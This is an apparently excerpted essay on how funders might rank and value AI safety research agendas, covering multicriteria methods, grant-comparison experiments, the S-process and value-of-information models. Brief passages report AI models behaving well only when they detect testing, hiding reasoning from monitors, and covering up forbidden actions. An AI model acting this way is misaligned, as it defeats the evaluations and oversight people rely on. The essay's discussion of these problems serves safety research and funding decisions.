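With the simplest function and equal weights, the three invented areas all have a net flow of 0. They also tie if P rises steadily with the lead and reaches 1 at two points, because A's two-point lead over B on importance then balances B's two one-point leads. But if we also code the top level of importance as 4, A's lead over C on importance grows from one point to two. The net flows become 1/12 for A, 0 for B and −1/12 for C, so the tie becomes a complete ranking.

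### Sampling the weights and codes

A funder can try thousands of sets of weights and codes instead of choosing one, which is the idea behind stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA). *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) describes a version that explores possible weights and reports how often each option takes each rank. *Ordinal criteria in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (2003) extends the method to criteria on which experts have only ranked the options.

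Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, explains the procedure. To draw weights for three criteria, the computer picks two random numbers between 0 and 1. These cut the interval into three pieces, whose lengths are the weights. For each ordinal criterion, it draws random values for the levels and sorts them to match the levels' order. It then ranks the options, usually by a weighted sum, and repeats the process. With 9,604 draws, each reported share is within one percentage point of its exact value with 95 per cent confidence.

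For the three invented areas, suppose the worst level on each criterion counts as 0, the best as 1 and the middle one as a random number in between. If the funder says nothing about weights, each area comes first in a third of draws, by symmetry. If the funder says only that importance has the largest weight and neglectedness the smallest, which is information the ratings don't contain, A comes first in about 92 per cent of draws.

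On the 2025 survey's published means, emergence and scaling leads CBRN evaluations by a third of a point on importance and trails by a twelfth of a point on tractability. A weighted sum ranks emergence and scaling first whenever importance has more than 20 per cent of the weight per point. If all weights are equally likely, emergence and scaling ranks first in 80 per cent of draws, CBRN evaluations in 20 per cent, and the other 74 areas in none. SMAA also reports the average weights with which an option ranks first. Here the average weight on importance is 60 per cent for emergence and scaling and 10 per cent for CBRN evaluations.

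These shares ignore the fact that only three or four people rated either area on each question. A full analysis would have to vary three things in each draw:

- the raters, by choosing a random sample from those who rated each area, with repeats allowed
- the codes for the five answers, using the same codes for every area
- the weights on importance and tractability

This analysis needs every individual answer, with an anonymous label for each respondent so that someone who rated several areas is kept in or dropped from all of them together. Mean scores and rater counts are not enough, because how recoding changes the means depends on who chose which answer. Individual answers would still not fully solve the problem of small samples. All three raters gave emergence and scaling a 5 for importance, so resampling them always gives a mean of 5. To represent the uncertainty, the analysis would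 have to pull such means towards the overall average, as the correction for the optimizer's curse did.

Drawing codes at random also involves assumptions. With the ends of a five-point scale fixed at 0 and 1, the three middle codes average 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the scale is evenly spaced on average. Very uneven scales are rare. For example, the 2026 security agenda valued ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 at 0, 1, 10 and 100. If we fix the codes at 0 and 100 and draw the two between them, both fall in the bottom tenth of the range, as 1 and 10 do, in only about 1% of draws. A funder who believes in such large steps should draw codes from a narrower range around them.

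Dias and Vetschera, in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, found a related bias when options have measured amounts, such as annual spending. If most options lie near the bottom of the range, sorting random values tends to produce curves that rise steeply there and then flatten, regardless of the funder's preferences. They recommend drawing a value near the middle of the range first, then one near the middle of each half, and so on.

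Drawing all weights equally can also favour a concern that several criteria measure. Tervonen describes a choice between ten sets of lifts for a tall building, in which four of the six criteria measured service to passengers and were closely correlated. Treating the six equally would have given service too much weight, so the analysts required cost and floor space to have at least 10 per cent of the weight each. Research funders who split tractability into "progress per dollar" and "progress per researcher" would face the same problem.

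### Objections and replies

Organisations have used outranking methods for real decisions. Bouyssou's list of these decisions includes choosing a motorway route in France, promoting naval officers in Portugal and allocating grants in Belgium. The list doesn't cover how the grants were scored or whether the method improved the choices.

Critics object that the thresholds are arbitrary. Bouyssou replies that looking for their true values makes little sense, since the decision maker is often an institution with only partly formed preferences. The thresholds are conventions, and the analyst should vary them before recommending anything. To set a veto on tractability, for example, the analyst could ask a funder to compare two areas, one that has the best tractability and one that has the worst but leads on everything else. If the funder accepts the second as at least as good, tractability needs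 no veto. If not, the analyst narrows the gap in tractability until the funder accepts it.

This reply is fair if someone varies the thresholds. Tervonen reports tests in which one outranking version of SMAA gave quite unstable results when the threshold for ignoring small differences changed. *SMAA-III* addresses this by sampling thresholds along with weights and measurements.

Another objection is that, as in AHP, a third area can change the order of two others. When the invented areas are ranked by net flow, using only the order of their ratings, B beats A if C is left out, but the two tie if C is included. Splitting C into two areas, each with C's ratings, changes A's net flow to 1/9 and B's to −1/9, so A beats B.

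Figueira and colleagues reply that such reversals are a sign of weak evidence for ranking the two options, and that a stable ranking can still be meaningless if it treats ordinal data as amounts. Both points are true, but a funding decision shouldn't change because a survey divides its list more or less finely. In PROMETHEE II, removing one of n areas can't reverse the order of two others whose net flows differ by more than 2/(n − 1), which is about 0.027 for 76 areas. Some versions of ELECTRE avoid the problem by comparing each area with fixed standards and sorting it into categories, so other areas don't affect the result and cycles can't arise. The filter that divided the survey's areas into three bands worked in a similar way.

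The most serious limitation for a funder is that outranking doesn't measure how much better one area is than another. The Government Analysis Function points out that it gives no estimate of benefit to compare with a separate estimate of cost. Figueira and colleagues agree that people who need a score for each option should use another method, though they warn that such scores are fragile.

The extension PROMETHEE V chooses a set of projects within a budget by maximising the sum of their net flows. This treats the flows as amounts of value, which they are not. Net flows add up to zero across the list, so some projects have negative flows unless all the flows are zero. If the only constraint is a spending limit, the method never funds the projects with negative flows, even when money is left over and they would do some good.

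## Comparing grants directly

A funder who needs to know how much better one area is than another can skip criteria and ask people to value whole areas, grants or papers. Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute tried this in two experiments in 2022, asking how many times as valuable one item was as another.

### Asking for ratios

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) had six people compare 15 works, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible.) An app showed them two works at a time, and they entered the value of the first relative to the second, such as 10 times or 0.01 times. The analytic hierarchy process also uses ratios, but its scale stops at 9.

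Answers like these are meant to form a ratio scale, and we can check whether they do by chaining comparisons. If someone says that A is worth 3 times as much as B, and B is worth 4 times as much as C, they should also say that A is worth 12 times as much as C. When all of a person's answers are consistent in this way, we can give one item a value of 1 and calculate the rest. Only the choice of that item is arbitrary. Separate ratings from 1 to 5 can't be checked this way, because no two of them imply a third.

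Fourteen comparisons are enough to place 15 items on a scale, and any others act as checks. The app chose its questions by merge sort, a standard sorting procedure that needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons. Merge sort skips any comparison that earlier answers already decide, so nobody could rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and inconsistencies could show up only in the sizes of the ratios.

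The comparisons revealed several inconsistencies. Multiplying three of Misha Yagudin's answers made one work 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin put the figure at 33 when comparing the two directly. Errors of just under a factor of two in each of the four answers would be enough to explain the gap. Gavin Leech paid particular attention to consistency and mostly achieved it, but two works still differed by a factor of 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it.

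### Combining the ratios

Sempere combined the estimates from different routes by taking their geometric mean. If three routes make B worth 60, 20 and 25 times as much as A, the combined estimate is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

As with the computer benchmarks, an ordinary average of ratios depends on which item is the reference. If one person says A is worth 4 times as much as B and another says B is worth 4 times as much as A, the average value of A relative to B is 2.125, and so is the average value of B relative to A. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

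The geometric mean also keeps chained comparisons consistent. Suppose one person values A at 2 times B and B at 8 times C, while another gives ratios of 8 and 2. Both think A is worth 16 times as much as C. The geometric means of their ratios are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, whereas the ordinary averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25.

Longer routes deserve less weight, because each extra answer adds error. A plain geometric mean of Yagudin's 400 and 33 is 115. Ryan Carey, commenting on the post, suggested placing the works on a logarithmic scale and using least squares to fit the gaps between them to all the answers. For these four answers, this method gives the direct comparison three times the weight of the three-step chain and makes the ratio 62.

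Geometric means work well for averaging out errors in judging a single ratio, but they understate the expected value of a real gamble, as averaged logarithmic scores do. They also fail when some values are negative. Sempere reports that this "wrought havoc" in the second experiment, where some participants thought certain grants might have done harm.

### Consistent answers that may be wrong

Perfectly consistent answers can still exaggerate every difference. Suppose three items are worth 12, 4 and 1, but someone answers as if they were worth the squares of those numbers, 144, 16 and 1. The person says the first is worth 9 times the second, the second 16 times the third, and the first 144 times the third. These answers pass the test because 9 × 16 = 144.

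Sempere's participants differed in much the same way. They ranked the works in fairly similar orders, but Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude and Leech's covered 12.6. The ratio between the highest and lowest values was therefore about 30 million times larger for Leech than for Moorhouse. Rescaling everyone's answers to the same range would give them equal influence on the combined order, but it would discard the sizes of the gaps, which the ratio questions were meant to measure.

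In the comments, Leech defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a short wiki article and the book *Superintelligence*. The article had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered an issue over 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Unlike survey ratings, these three criteria have real zeros, but multiplying them still assumes that value is proportional to each. Another commenter, Linch Zhang, admitted having little intuition about such values, because most of the impact of research depends on whether particular chains of events occur.

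### Nine AI safety grants

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) describes the second experiment. Sempere recruited six people who knew the field to estimate, in hindsight, how much difference each of nine grants had made. They could answer with ranges. These were the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made to reduce AI risk in 2018, including $1,145,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, and $100,000 to the research group AI Impacts.

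Participants first used the app. They then filled in a tree of comparisons, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category and the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess. About a month later, most participants discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 points of value among the grants.

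Five people used both methods, which gave 45 pairs of 90 per cent ranges, each pair from one person for one grant. In 19 pairs, the two ranges didn't overlap. If each range had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, both would contain it, and therefore overlap, at least 80 per cent of the time. We should then expect at most 9 of the 45 pairs not to overlap. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, perhaps because the instructions didn't say whether to estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value.

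People's final ranges mostly overlapped. But for the first grant on the list, one person's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with almost anything. Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, since it could reflect shared knowledge or social pressure, and suggests comparing the results with those of a separate group. Anchoring may also have contributed, because everyone received a briefing that included Sempere's own opinions of the grants.

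The exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. Sempere estimated that, at that rate, evaluating all the grants made in effective altruism each year would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers. Sempere suggested using the method for quick evaluations and modelling a grant's path to impact for more important decisions.

### Why a ranking doesn't divide a budget

Even with accurate values for whole grants, a funder can't tell how to divide money, because the first $50,000 an organisation receives may do far more good than the next $50,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, therefore asks evaluators about marginal value, or the good that a little more money would do. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process".

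*Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024) describes the steps from the viewpoint of an evaluator, or "recommender". Applicants normally qualify by winning an early grant of at least $10,000 from one of the fund's "speculation granters". In 2024, 12 recommenders then studied the applications and discussed them in three or four three-hour meetings. Each recommender drew a curve for every applicant, showing how the value of further dollars falls as the applicant's funding grows. The funder decided how much money each recommender would control. An algorithm then cycled through the recommenders, each time giving $1,000 of that recommender's money to the applicant where they thought it would do the most good, given everything allocated so far.

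In an invented example with one recommender, the first $1,000 for applicant A is worth 10 units of good, and the value of each further $1,000 falls steadily to zero at $100,000. For applicant B it starts at 6 and reaches zero at $600,000. The first $40,000 goes to A, which brings the value of its next $1,000 down to 6. From then on, the algorithm keeps the two marginal values equal:

| Budget | To A | To B | Value of the next $1,000 |
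|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 6 |
| $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 5 |
| $370,000 | $70,000 | $300,000 | 3 |

A's share falls from the whole budget to 19 per cent, although the recommender's opinions don't change. No ranking of A and B can show this shift. With $150,000, a funder who ranked A first and gave it the full $100,000 and the rest to B would get about 788 units of good, compared with 925 from the allocation in the table. Ranking by total value would put B first, because B could produce 1,800 units if fully funded and A only 500.

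The allocation does follow from a different kind of ranking, in which each item is a particular $1,000 for a particular applicant. Each turn depends only on which available $1,000 the recommender values most, so changing the recommender's marginal values doesn't affect the allocation if their order stays the same. A recommender can therefore exaggerate every difference, as some of Sempere's participants may have done, without changing the result.

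The same approach works for research areas. The 80,000 Hours product estimates one point on an area's curve, the value of an extra dollar at current spending. If returns are logarithmic, that value is inversely proportional to spending, which gives the rest of the curve. In the earlier example, evaluation methods received $10 million a year, interpretability received $100 million, and the next million did ten times as much good in evaluation methods. A funder with a large budget should give the first $90 million to evaluation methods. An extra dollar would then do equal good in either area, so the funder should split the rest evenly.

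### Champions and averages

When there are several recommenders, an applicant mainly needs one who values it highly. Suppose a second recommender agrees about A, sees no value in B, and likes applicant C, whose value per $1,000 starts at 9 and falls to zero at $900,000. If each recommender controls $145,000, the algorithm gives about $50,000 to A, $100,000 to B and $140,000 to C. Using the plain average of their curves would instead give about $66,000 to A, $224,000 to C and nothing to B.

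The fund uses both approaches. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the 12 human recommenders and a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages their curves, recommended $34.33 million in total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, got $1,607,000, with $1,561,000 of it from the three recommenders in a track focused on freedom and none from the synthetic recommender. FAR AI, a safety research organisation, got $919,000, with $676,000 of it from the synthetic recommender.

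These figures show who paid, but not how much the recommenders disagreed. Once one recommender has funded an organisation, the others see less value in giving it another dollar, so they may give it little even if they rate it highly.

Relying on champions helps unusual projects that a committee might reject. It also risks the optimizer's curse, because the most enthusiastic recommender may have made the largest error. On average, the highest of 12 independent and equally noisy estimates is too high by about 1.6 standard errors.

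The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also simulates larger budgets. With another $5 million, SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, would get $780,000 more and METR, which tests advanced AI models, would get $220,000 more. With another $15 million, METR would get the larger increase, $1,210,000 compared with SecureBio's $950,000. Some of this change may be because the simulation divided the last $10 million between recommenders by a different rule.

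For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million through a main round and three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

### Weak points of the S-process

The curves are only as good as the judgments behind them, which recommenders have little time to form. Zvi had about $1 million to direct and well over 100 applications, most of which Zvi read once. Zvi felt most confident when a trusted person vouched for a project or its achievements were easy to verify, and acknowledged that this favours insiders.

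The shape of the curve can also favor large requests. Before 2024, recommenders set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money became useless, and how sharply the curve bent between them. If the curve is a straight line ending at the amount requested, the first $50,000 halves the marginal value of funding a $100,000 request but lowers it by only a tenth for a $500,000 request. Recommenders can now build curves from several straight segments, valuing the first $100,000 highly and anything beyond it at zero.

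Recommenders can also game the process by undervaluing an organisation they expect others to fund. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, discusses this in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation published by Chen. Habryka thinks it helps that funders decide last, because they can see the recommenders' reasoning and where the money would go before committing it. But he objects to the fund's wish that every recommender read every application, and would let them specialise.

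Habryka has since launched a rival platform, introduced in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). The grants in its first round, planned at about $20 million, have now been decided. The platform pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money they recommend, which rewards them for recommending more, although funders make the final decisions.

The S-process has some feedback, but it comes from other people's opinions. Speculation granters get more money to give away if the main round's recommenders later rate their grants highly. This rewards them for predicting what the recommenders will think, whether or not the grants reduce any risk.

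## Modelling what research would change

Scores, votes and grant comparisons rank areas by what people believe now, without putting a value on finding out more before choosing. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the person making it learned something first. In AI safety, a funder can use it to decide whether to pay for a pilot before committing to an agenda. It can also help value the agenda itself, which may be useful because its results would inform someone else's decision, such as whether a company should release a model.

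### Perfect information and an imperfect pilot

In an invented example, agenda X has a 30 per cent chance of producing 100 units of good and otherwise produces nothing, while agenda Y is certain to produce 25. A funder can afford only one. X's expected value is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so the funder chooses X.

If the funder could learn in advance whether X would work, they would choose X when it would and Y when it wouldn't. The expected result would then be

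0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 25 = 47.5.

The expected value of perfect information is the improvement, 47.5 − 30 = 17.5 units. No study of X can be worth more than that to this funder. ACTA's *Pre-trial VOI analyses*, a webinar page on planning clinical trials, gives the shortcut of multiplying the chance of a wrong decision by the loss it causes. Choosing X is wrong 70 per cent of the time and then loses the 25 units that Y would have produced, so the result is again 0.7 × 25 = 17.5.

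Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a pilot gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not X would work:

| | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| X would work | 24% | 6% |
| X would fail | 14% | 56% |

After a favourable result, X's chance of working is 24/38, or 63 per cent, so the funder chooses X. After an unfavourable result it is 6/62, or about 10 per cent, so the funder switches to Y. The expected result is 0.24 × 100 + 0.62 × 25 = 39.5. The pilot's expected value of sample information is therefore 9.5 units, before subtracting its cost. By switching to Y, the funder avoids a failure 56 per cent of the time, gaining 25 units, and misses a success 6 per cent of the time, losing 75.

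Above about 56 per cent accuracy, each extra percentage point adds 0.4 units to the pilot's value. A less accurate pilot is worth nothing, because X would still look better than Y after an unfavourable result.

Multiplying a probability by an amount of good is legitimate because a probability has a fixed zero and a fixed maximum, and the units of good form a ratio scale. Expected values keep their order even if the zero for good moves, provided the calculation includes failure as well as success. If we add 10 units to every outcome, X is worth 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 10 = 40 and Y is worth 35. A product of ratings has no term for failure, so moving the zero can reverse the ranking.

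But X's expected value of 30 doesn't include the value of the pilot. An agenda certain to produce 30 units would have the same expected value, and testing it first would be pointless. The next table varies X's chance of working and keeps everything else the same:

| Chance that X works | Expected value of X | Choice without a pilot | Value of perfect information | Value of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
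| 5% | 5 | Y | 3.75 | 0 |
| 15% | 15 | Y | 11.25 | 4.75 |
| 30% | 30 | X | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 50 | X | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 90 | X | 2.5 | 0 |

Information is worth most when the choice is close. At 15 per cent, X would rank well below Y by expected value, but a pilot of X would be worth more than it would be at 50 per cent.

### Research that informs a later decision

Now take a company deciding whether to release a new model. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous in a way nobody has noticed. Releasing it does 10 units of good if it is safe and 200 units of harm if it is dangerous, and holding it back does neither. Safety research has produced a test that flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. The decision tree has a branch for each result:

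| What the company knows | How often | Chance of danger | Expected value of releasing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | always | 2% | 5.8 | release |
| Test flags the model | 6.7% | 27% | −46.4 | hold back |
| Test doesn't flag it | 93.3% | 0.2% | 9.55 | release |

With the test, the expected value is 0.067 × 0 + 0.933 × 9.55 = 8.91. That is 3.11 units more than without it.

Releasing is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is below about 4.8 per cent. If a weaker test flags 60 per cent of dangerous models and 40 per cent of safe ones, a flag raises the chance of danger only from 2 to 3 per cent. The company should release the model either way, so the weaker test has no value for this decision, although its result is evidence. Even a perfect test has no value for the decision if the company will release the model whatever the result.

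Research can also do good without directly informing a decision. A better training method can make a model safer without affecting any decision about its release, and a finding that changes no decisions today may lead to a later finding that does.

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave well only during the test. Suppose this cuts the test's detection rate from 90 to 30 per cent. The test's value then falls from 3.11 to 0.71 units, and it would be worth nothing if the detection rate fell below about 12 per cent. A tool that restored the original rate would be worth 2.4 units per release. Anthropic has worked on this problem by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being evaluated. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind researchers argue for choosing problems by their practical use, uses that work as its motivating example.

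We can value the agenda that might produce such a test by multiplying four quantities: the probability that the research succeeds, the probability that the company acts on the results if it does, the gain per release and the number of releases. With probabilities of 20 and 50 per cent, a gain of 3.11 units per release and 20 releases, the agenda is worth about 6.2 units. The quantities can be multiplied because each has a true zero. The two probabilities can be multiplied even if they are related, because the second assumes that the research has succeeded.

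### What health funders can calculate

Health economists use the same method to decide which trials to fund. The reasoning in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research to support research prioritisation* is that better information can improve health by improving decisions about what care to pay for.

For example, *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* evaluates a way of checking whether patients with a penicillin allergy on their records are really allergic. It values a follow-on trial by estimating the gain per patient and applying it to the 79,877 people likely to be eligible over ten years. The information would be worth £249 per patient if the trial measured only clinical outcomes, and £3,097 if it also measured costs and quality of life. The totals, after discounting future benefits and subtracting the trial's cost, are £17.2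 million and £241.5 million. The choice of measurements would matter far more than the trial's size, because uncertainty about quality of life was the main obstacle to a good decision.

The analysis also gives a smaller sample size than the usual calculation. A conventional target, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference in treatment failure, would need 1,267 more participants and cost £2.37 million. The net value is highest with 840 more, at a cost of £1.85 million. The other 427 would cost about £520,000 but add only about £300,000 in value. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* notes that researchers have typically used such analyses to supplement the conventional calculation.

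*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective, of 24 randomised controlled trial designs* compares possible trials of an online programme that helps people keep weight off. Most designs would cost more than their information was worth. The best, a large two-year trial that recruited from all the weight-loss services considered, had a net value of about £13 million. Because overheads made up so much of the cost, a bigger or longer trial cost only modestly more.

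Lists of criteria are often worse for deciding when to stop research. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* concerns studies of how to run trials well, such as how to recruit participants. The original guidance had five criteria for deciding whether to repeat a study, but existing evidence was so sparse that researchers applying them would rarely decide against it. The update adds value of information as a sixth criterion.

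These calculations work because earlier trials supply the probabilities and the decision is known in advance. A large part of health funding goes to basic science, where neither usually holds. The same is true of much alignment research.

### Models of AI safety funding

Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, which allows for AI projects doing harm, compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk (threats such as human extinction). Users enter a range of possible values for each input, and the computer draws 150,000 random combinations. In most of these, a project to reduce existential risk makes no difference, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the project failed to stop it. In a few it saves humanity, and in others it backfires.

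When users allow for a long future, the results for existential risk depend mostly on how long humanity's descendants would survive and how fast they would spread through space. The value of each life makes little difference by comparison. Rare, extreme draws affect the average so much that it can switch between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 draws to the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of draws. These inputs would do little to help a funder compare two alignment agendas that both aim to prevent extinction, because they would multiply the value of both by the same factor.

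The model's separate module for research projects is closer to value-of-information analysis, though it covers only global health and animal welfare. It values research by the money that moves to something better as a result. Suppose a $1 million study has a 10 per cent chance of finding a use of money that does 50 per cent more good, and a funder who learns of it has a 50 per cent chance of moving $50 million there. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $50 million, which equals the good that $1.25 million does in its present use. Subtracting the study's cost leaves $250,000. If the funder would move only $30 million, the expected gain would be $750,000, less than the study's cost.

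In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a donation fund that uses a newer model. The model estimates each charitable fund's effects in six future periods under eight attitudes to risk, then combines the results across 14 worldviews, which differ in their moral weights and in how much they value the future. A member of the team confirmed that giving any weight meaningfully above zero to effects more than 500 years away can greatly raise the scores of funds that reduce catastrophic risk. Using several worldviews, some of which give those effects no weight, limits how much this changes the final allocation.

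In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, instead modelled programmes that bring people into the field. Its models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make AI systems fail. Each adjustment is an exchange rate, so the adjustments can be multiplied together, unlike ratings on a form. For example, a topic has a relevance of 3 if an hour spent on it is worth three hours on adversarial robustness.

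Relevance has a large influence on the results. The models estimated that a $65,000 competition on detecting Trojans, or hidden harmful behaviour, was worth 26 research years. For a hypothetical competition on power-averseness, with a smaller prize and a total cost of $50,000, the estimate was 490. The format was the same, so the topic accounts for the nearly nineteenfold rise. Dan Hendrycks gave high-level guidance on the models, and the table he published with Woodside in 2022 rated the two topics only one dot apart, on neglectedness. Multiplying each topic's dots would have given power-averseness a score of 18 and Trojans 12.

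The other influential input was the yearly change in the value of research, because students may take eight years to finish a PhD. In the models, research loses 20 per cent of its value with each year's delay, so one research year now is worth about six in eight years' time. For someone who thinks research becomes 20 per cent more valuable each year, one research year now is worth only 0.23 of a year then. The two values differ by a factor of about 26, which is enough to change whether programmes for students or professionals look better.

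Readers can check such inputs because the code is public. One commenter on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* could not find where the calculation used a tenfold difference in ability described in the text, because every ability setting they found was equal to one. But a research year measures the amount of work done, not its effect on decisions. Unless someone had lowered the work's relevance, the models would count it in full even if nobody would act on the results.

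### Anthropic's change of agenda

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a choice like the one between X and Y. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

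Most of the published reasons are about the nearer-term work becoming more valuable. Companies can monitor a model partly by reading its written reasoning, but this may get harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

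In the example, the funder should switch from X to Y if X's chance of success falls below 25 per cent or if Y's value rises above 30. Lindsey's reasons mostly resemble the second case. There was also evidence that the nearer-term work was feasible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. When they used the method in pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

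Other recent evidence makes the older aim look more achievable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early examples in which single neurons seemed to do unrelated jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary audits suggest that roughly 90 per cent of neuron functions in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how one separates one job from several.

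Understanding neurons may also directly help with safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models.

Such results should make a team switch back to X only if X is now worth more than Y. Suppose X's chance of success had fallen to 20 per cent, and a new result is three times as likely if X will work as if it won't. The chance rises to 43 per cent, so X is worth 43 units. The team should switch back if Y is still worth its original 25 units, but not if Y has risen to 45. Lindsey gives no probabilities, so outsiders can't tell how much new evidence would reverse the decision.

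### Funding now or waiting

AI systems already do some of this research. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent select some of the neurons they studied, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested AI agents as auditors. If such agents keep improving quickly, a dollar may buy much more research next year than today.

A funder should wait if the factor by which a dollar's research buying power grows, multiplied by the share of the research's value that remains, is more than 1. Suppose a dollar will buy three times as much research in a year. If half of the decisions that the research could inform are still open by then, waiting does 1.5 times as much good as spending now. If only a quarter are open, waiting does 0.75 times as much, so the funder should spend now.

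A threefold gain may be too high if agents speed up only part of the work. Suppose half of a project's budget goes to tasks that become ten times cheaper, and the other half goes to computing power and human checking, which cost the same as before. The total cost falls to 55 per cent of what it was, so a dollar buys only 1.8 times as much.

The Center for AI Safety based its 20 per cent discount mainly on the claim that new research fields often grow exponentially, so early researchers can attract many others and influence the whole field's direction. This argument for early funding is weaker if a company can assign thousands of AI agents to a topic in a day. But people still have to choose the topics, and early work can inform that choice.

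Some research also has to be done before AI agents can help safely. Funders who plan to leave alignment research to these agents need ways to tell whether the agents' results are sound. Such tests lose much of their value if they arrive after people have started relying on the results.

Waiting can also bring information. If another group is running the 80 per cent accurate pilot of X and will publish the result in a year, a funder who waits can expect 39.5 units instead of 30. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay reduces the value of both agendas by less than 24 per cent. A funder who can't rely on others could pay for a pilot now and keep the rest of the money until the result arrives.

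### Objections to the models

A decision may need only a rough range for X's chance of working. This helps because the 30 per cent figure is uncertain, and in AI safety such numbers are often one person's guess. If the pilot costs 2 units, it is worth funding as long as X's chance of working is between about 11 and 51 per cent. Two people who put that chance at 15 and 45 per cent would choose different agendas today, but both should pay for the pilot. If a decision does change within the plausible range, the funder at least knows which number to investigate.

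Misjudging the quality of evidence can do more harm. If the funder believes the pilot is right 80 per cent of the time but it is right only half the time, following it gives an expected 27.5 units, less than the funder would expect from ignoring it and choosing X.

Leaving out an option can also completely change the estimated value of a pilot. If a third agenda would certainly produce 65 units, the funder should choose it whatever the pilot shows, so the pilot is worth nothing. An advantage of product scores is that adding an area doesn't change the scores of the others, but they can't show when a new option has made further study of an old one unnecessary.

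A model can have the wrong structure as well as the wrong inputs. Rethink Priorities warns that its 2023 model doesn't represent structural error. It also warns that the model draws its inputs independently, although a link between the chance of backfiring and the speed of space colonisation could make the expected value of reducing existential risk hugely negative. The model's ranges can also give false confidence, because someone has to choose their endpoints. The optimizer's curse applies to the results of such models as much as to survey scores.

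Rethink Priorities defends explicit models by arguing that there is little reason to think the implicit models in people's heads do better. That is persuasive for choices that people have to make anyway, but it doesn't justify trusting a precise answer. A funder who multiplies importance by tractability also makes assumptions about what failure is worth, what else the money could do and when the results will arrive. The formula leaves these assumptions out, so nobody can vary them and see whether the ranking changes.

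Detailed models take time to build, so the effort should depend on how much money they might redirect. For this reason, Rethink Priorities plans to put more work into its model as its fund grows. Simpler models are also possible. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used a deliberately minimal method to value nine proposed cancer trials for a committee of 12, whose members also scored each proposal from 1 to 5.

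A funder can start by calculating the value of perfect information, which in the example depends only on X's chance of working, its value if it works and the value of Y. If a proposed pilot costs more than perfect information would be worth, the funder doesn't need to estimate the pilot's accuracy.
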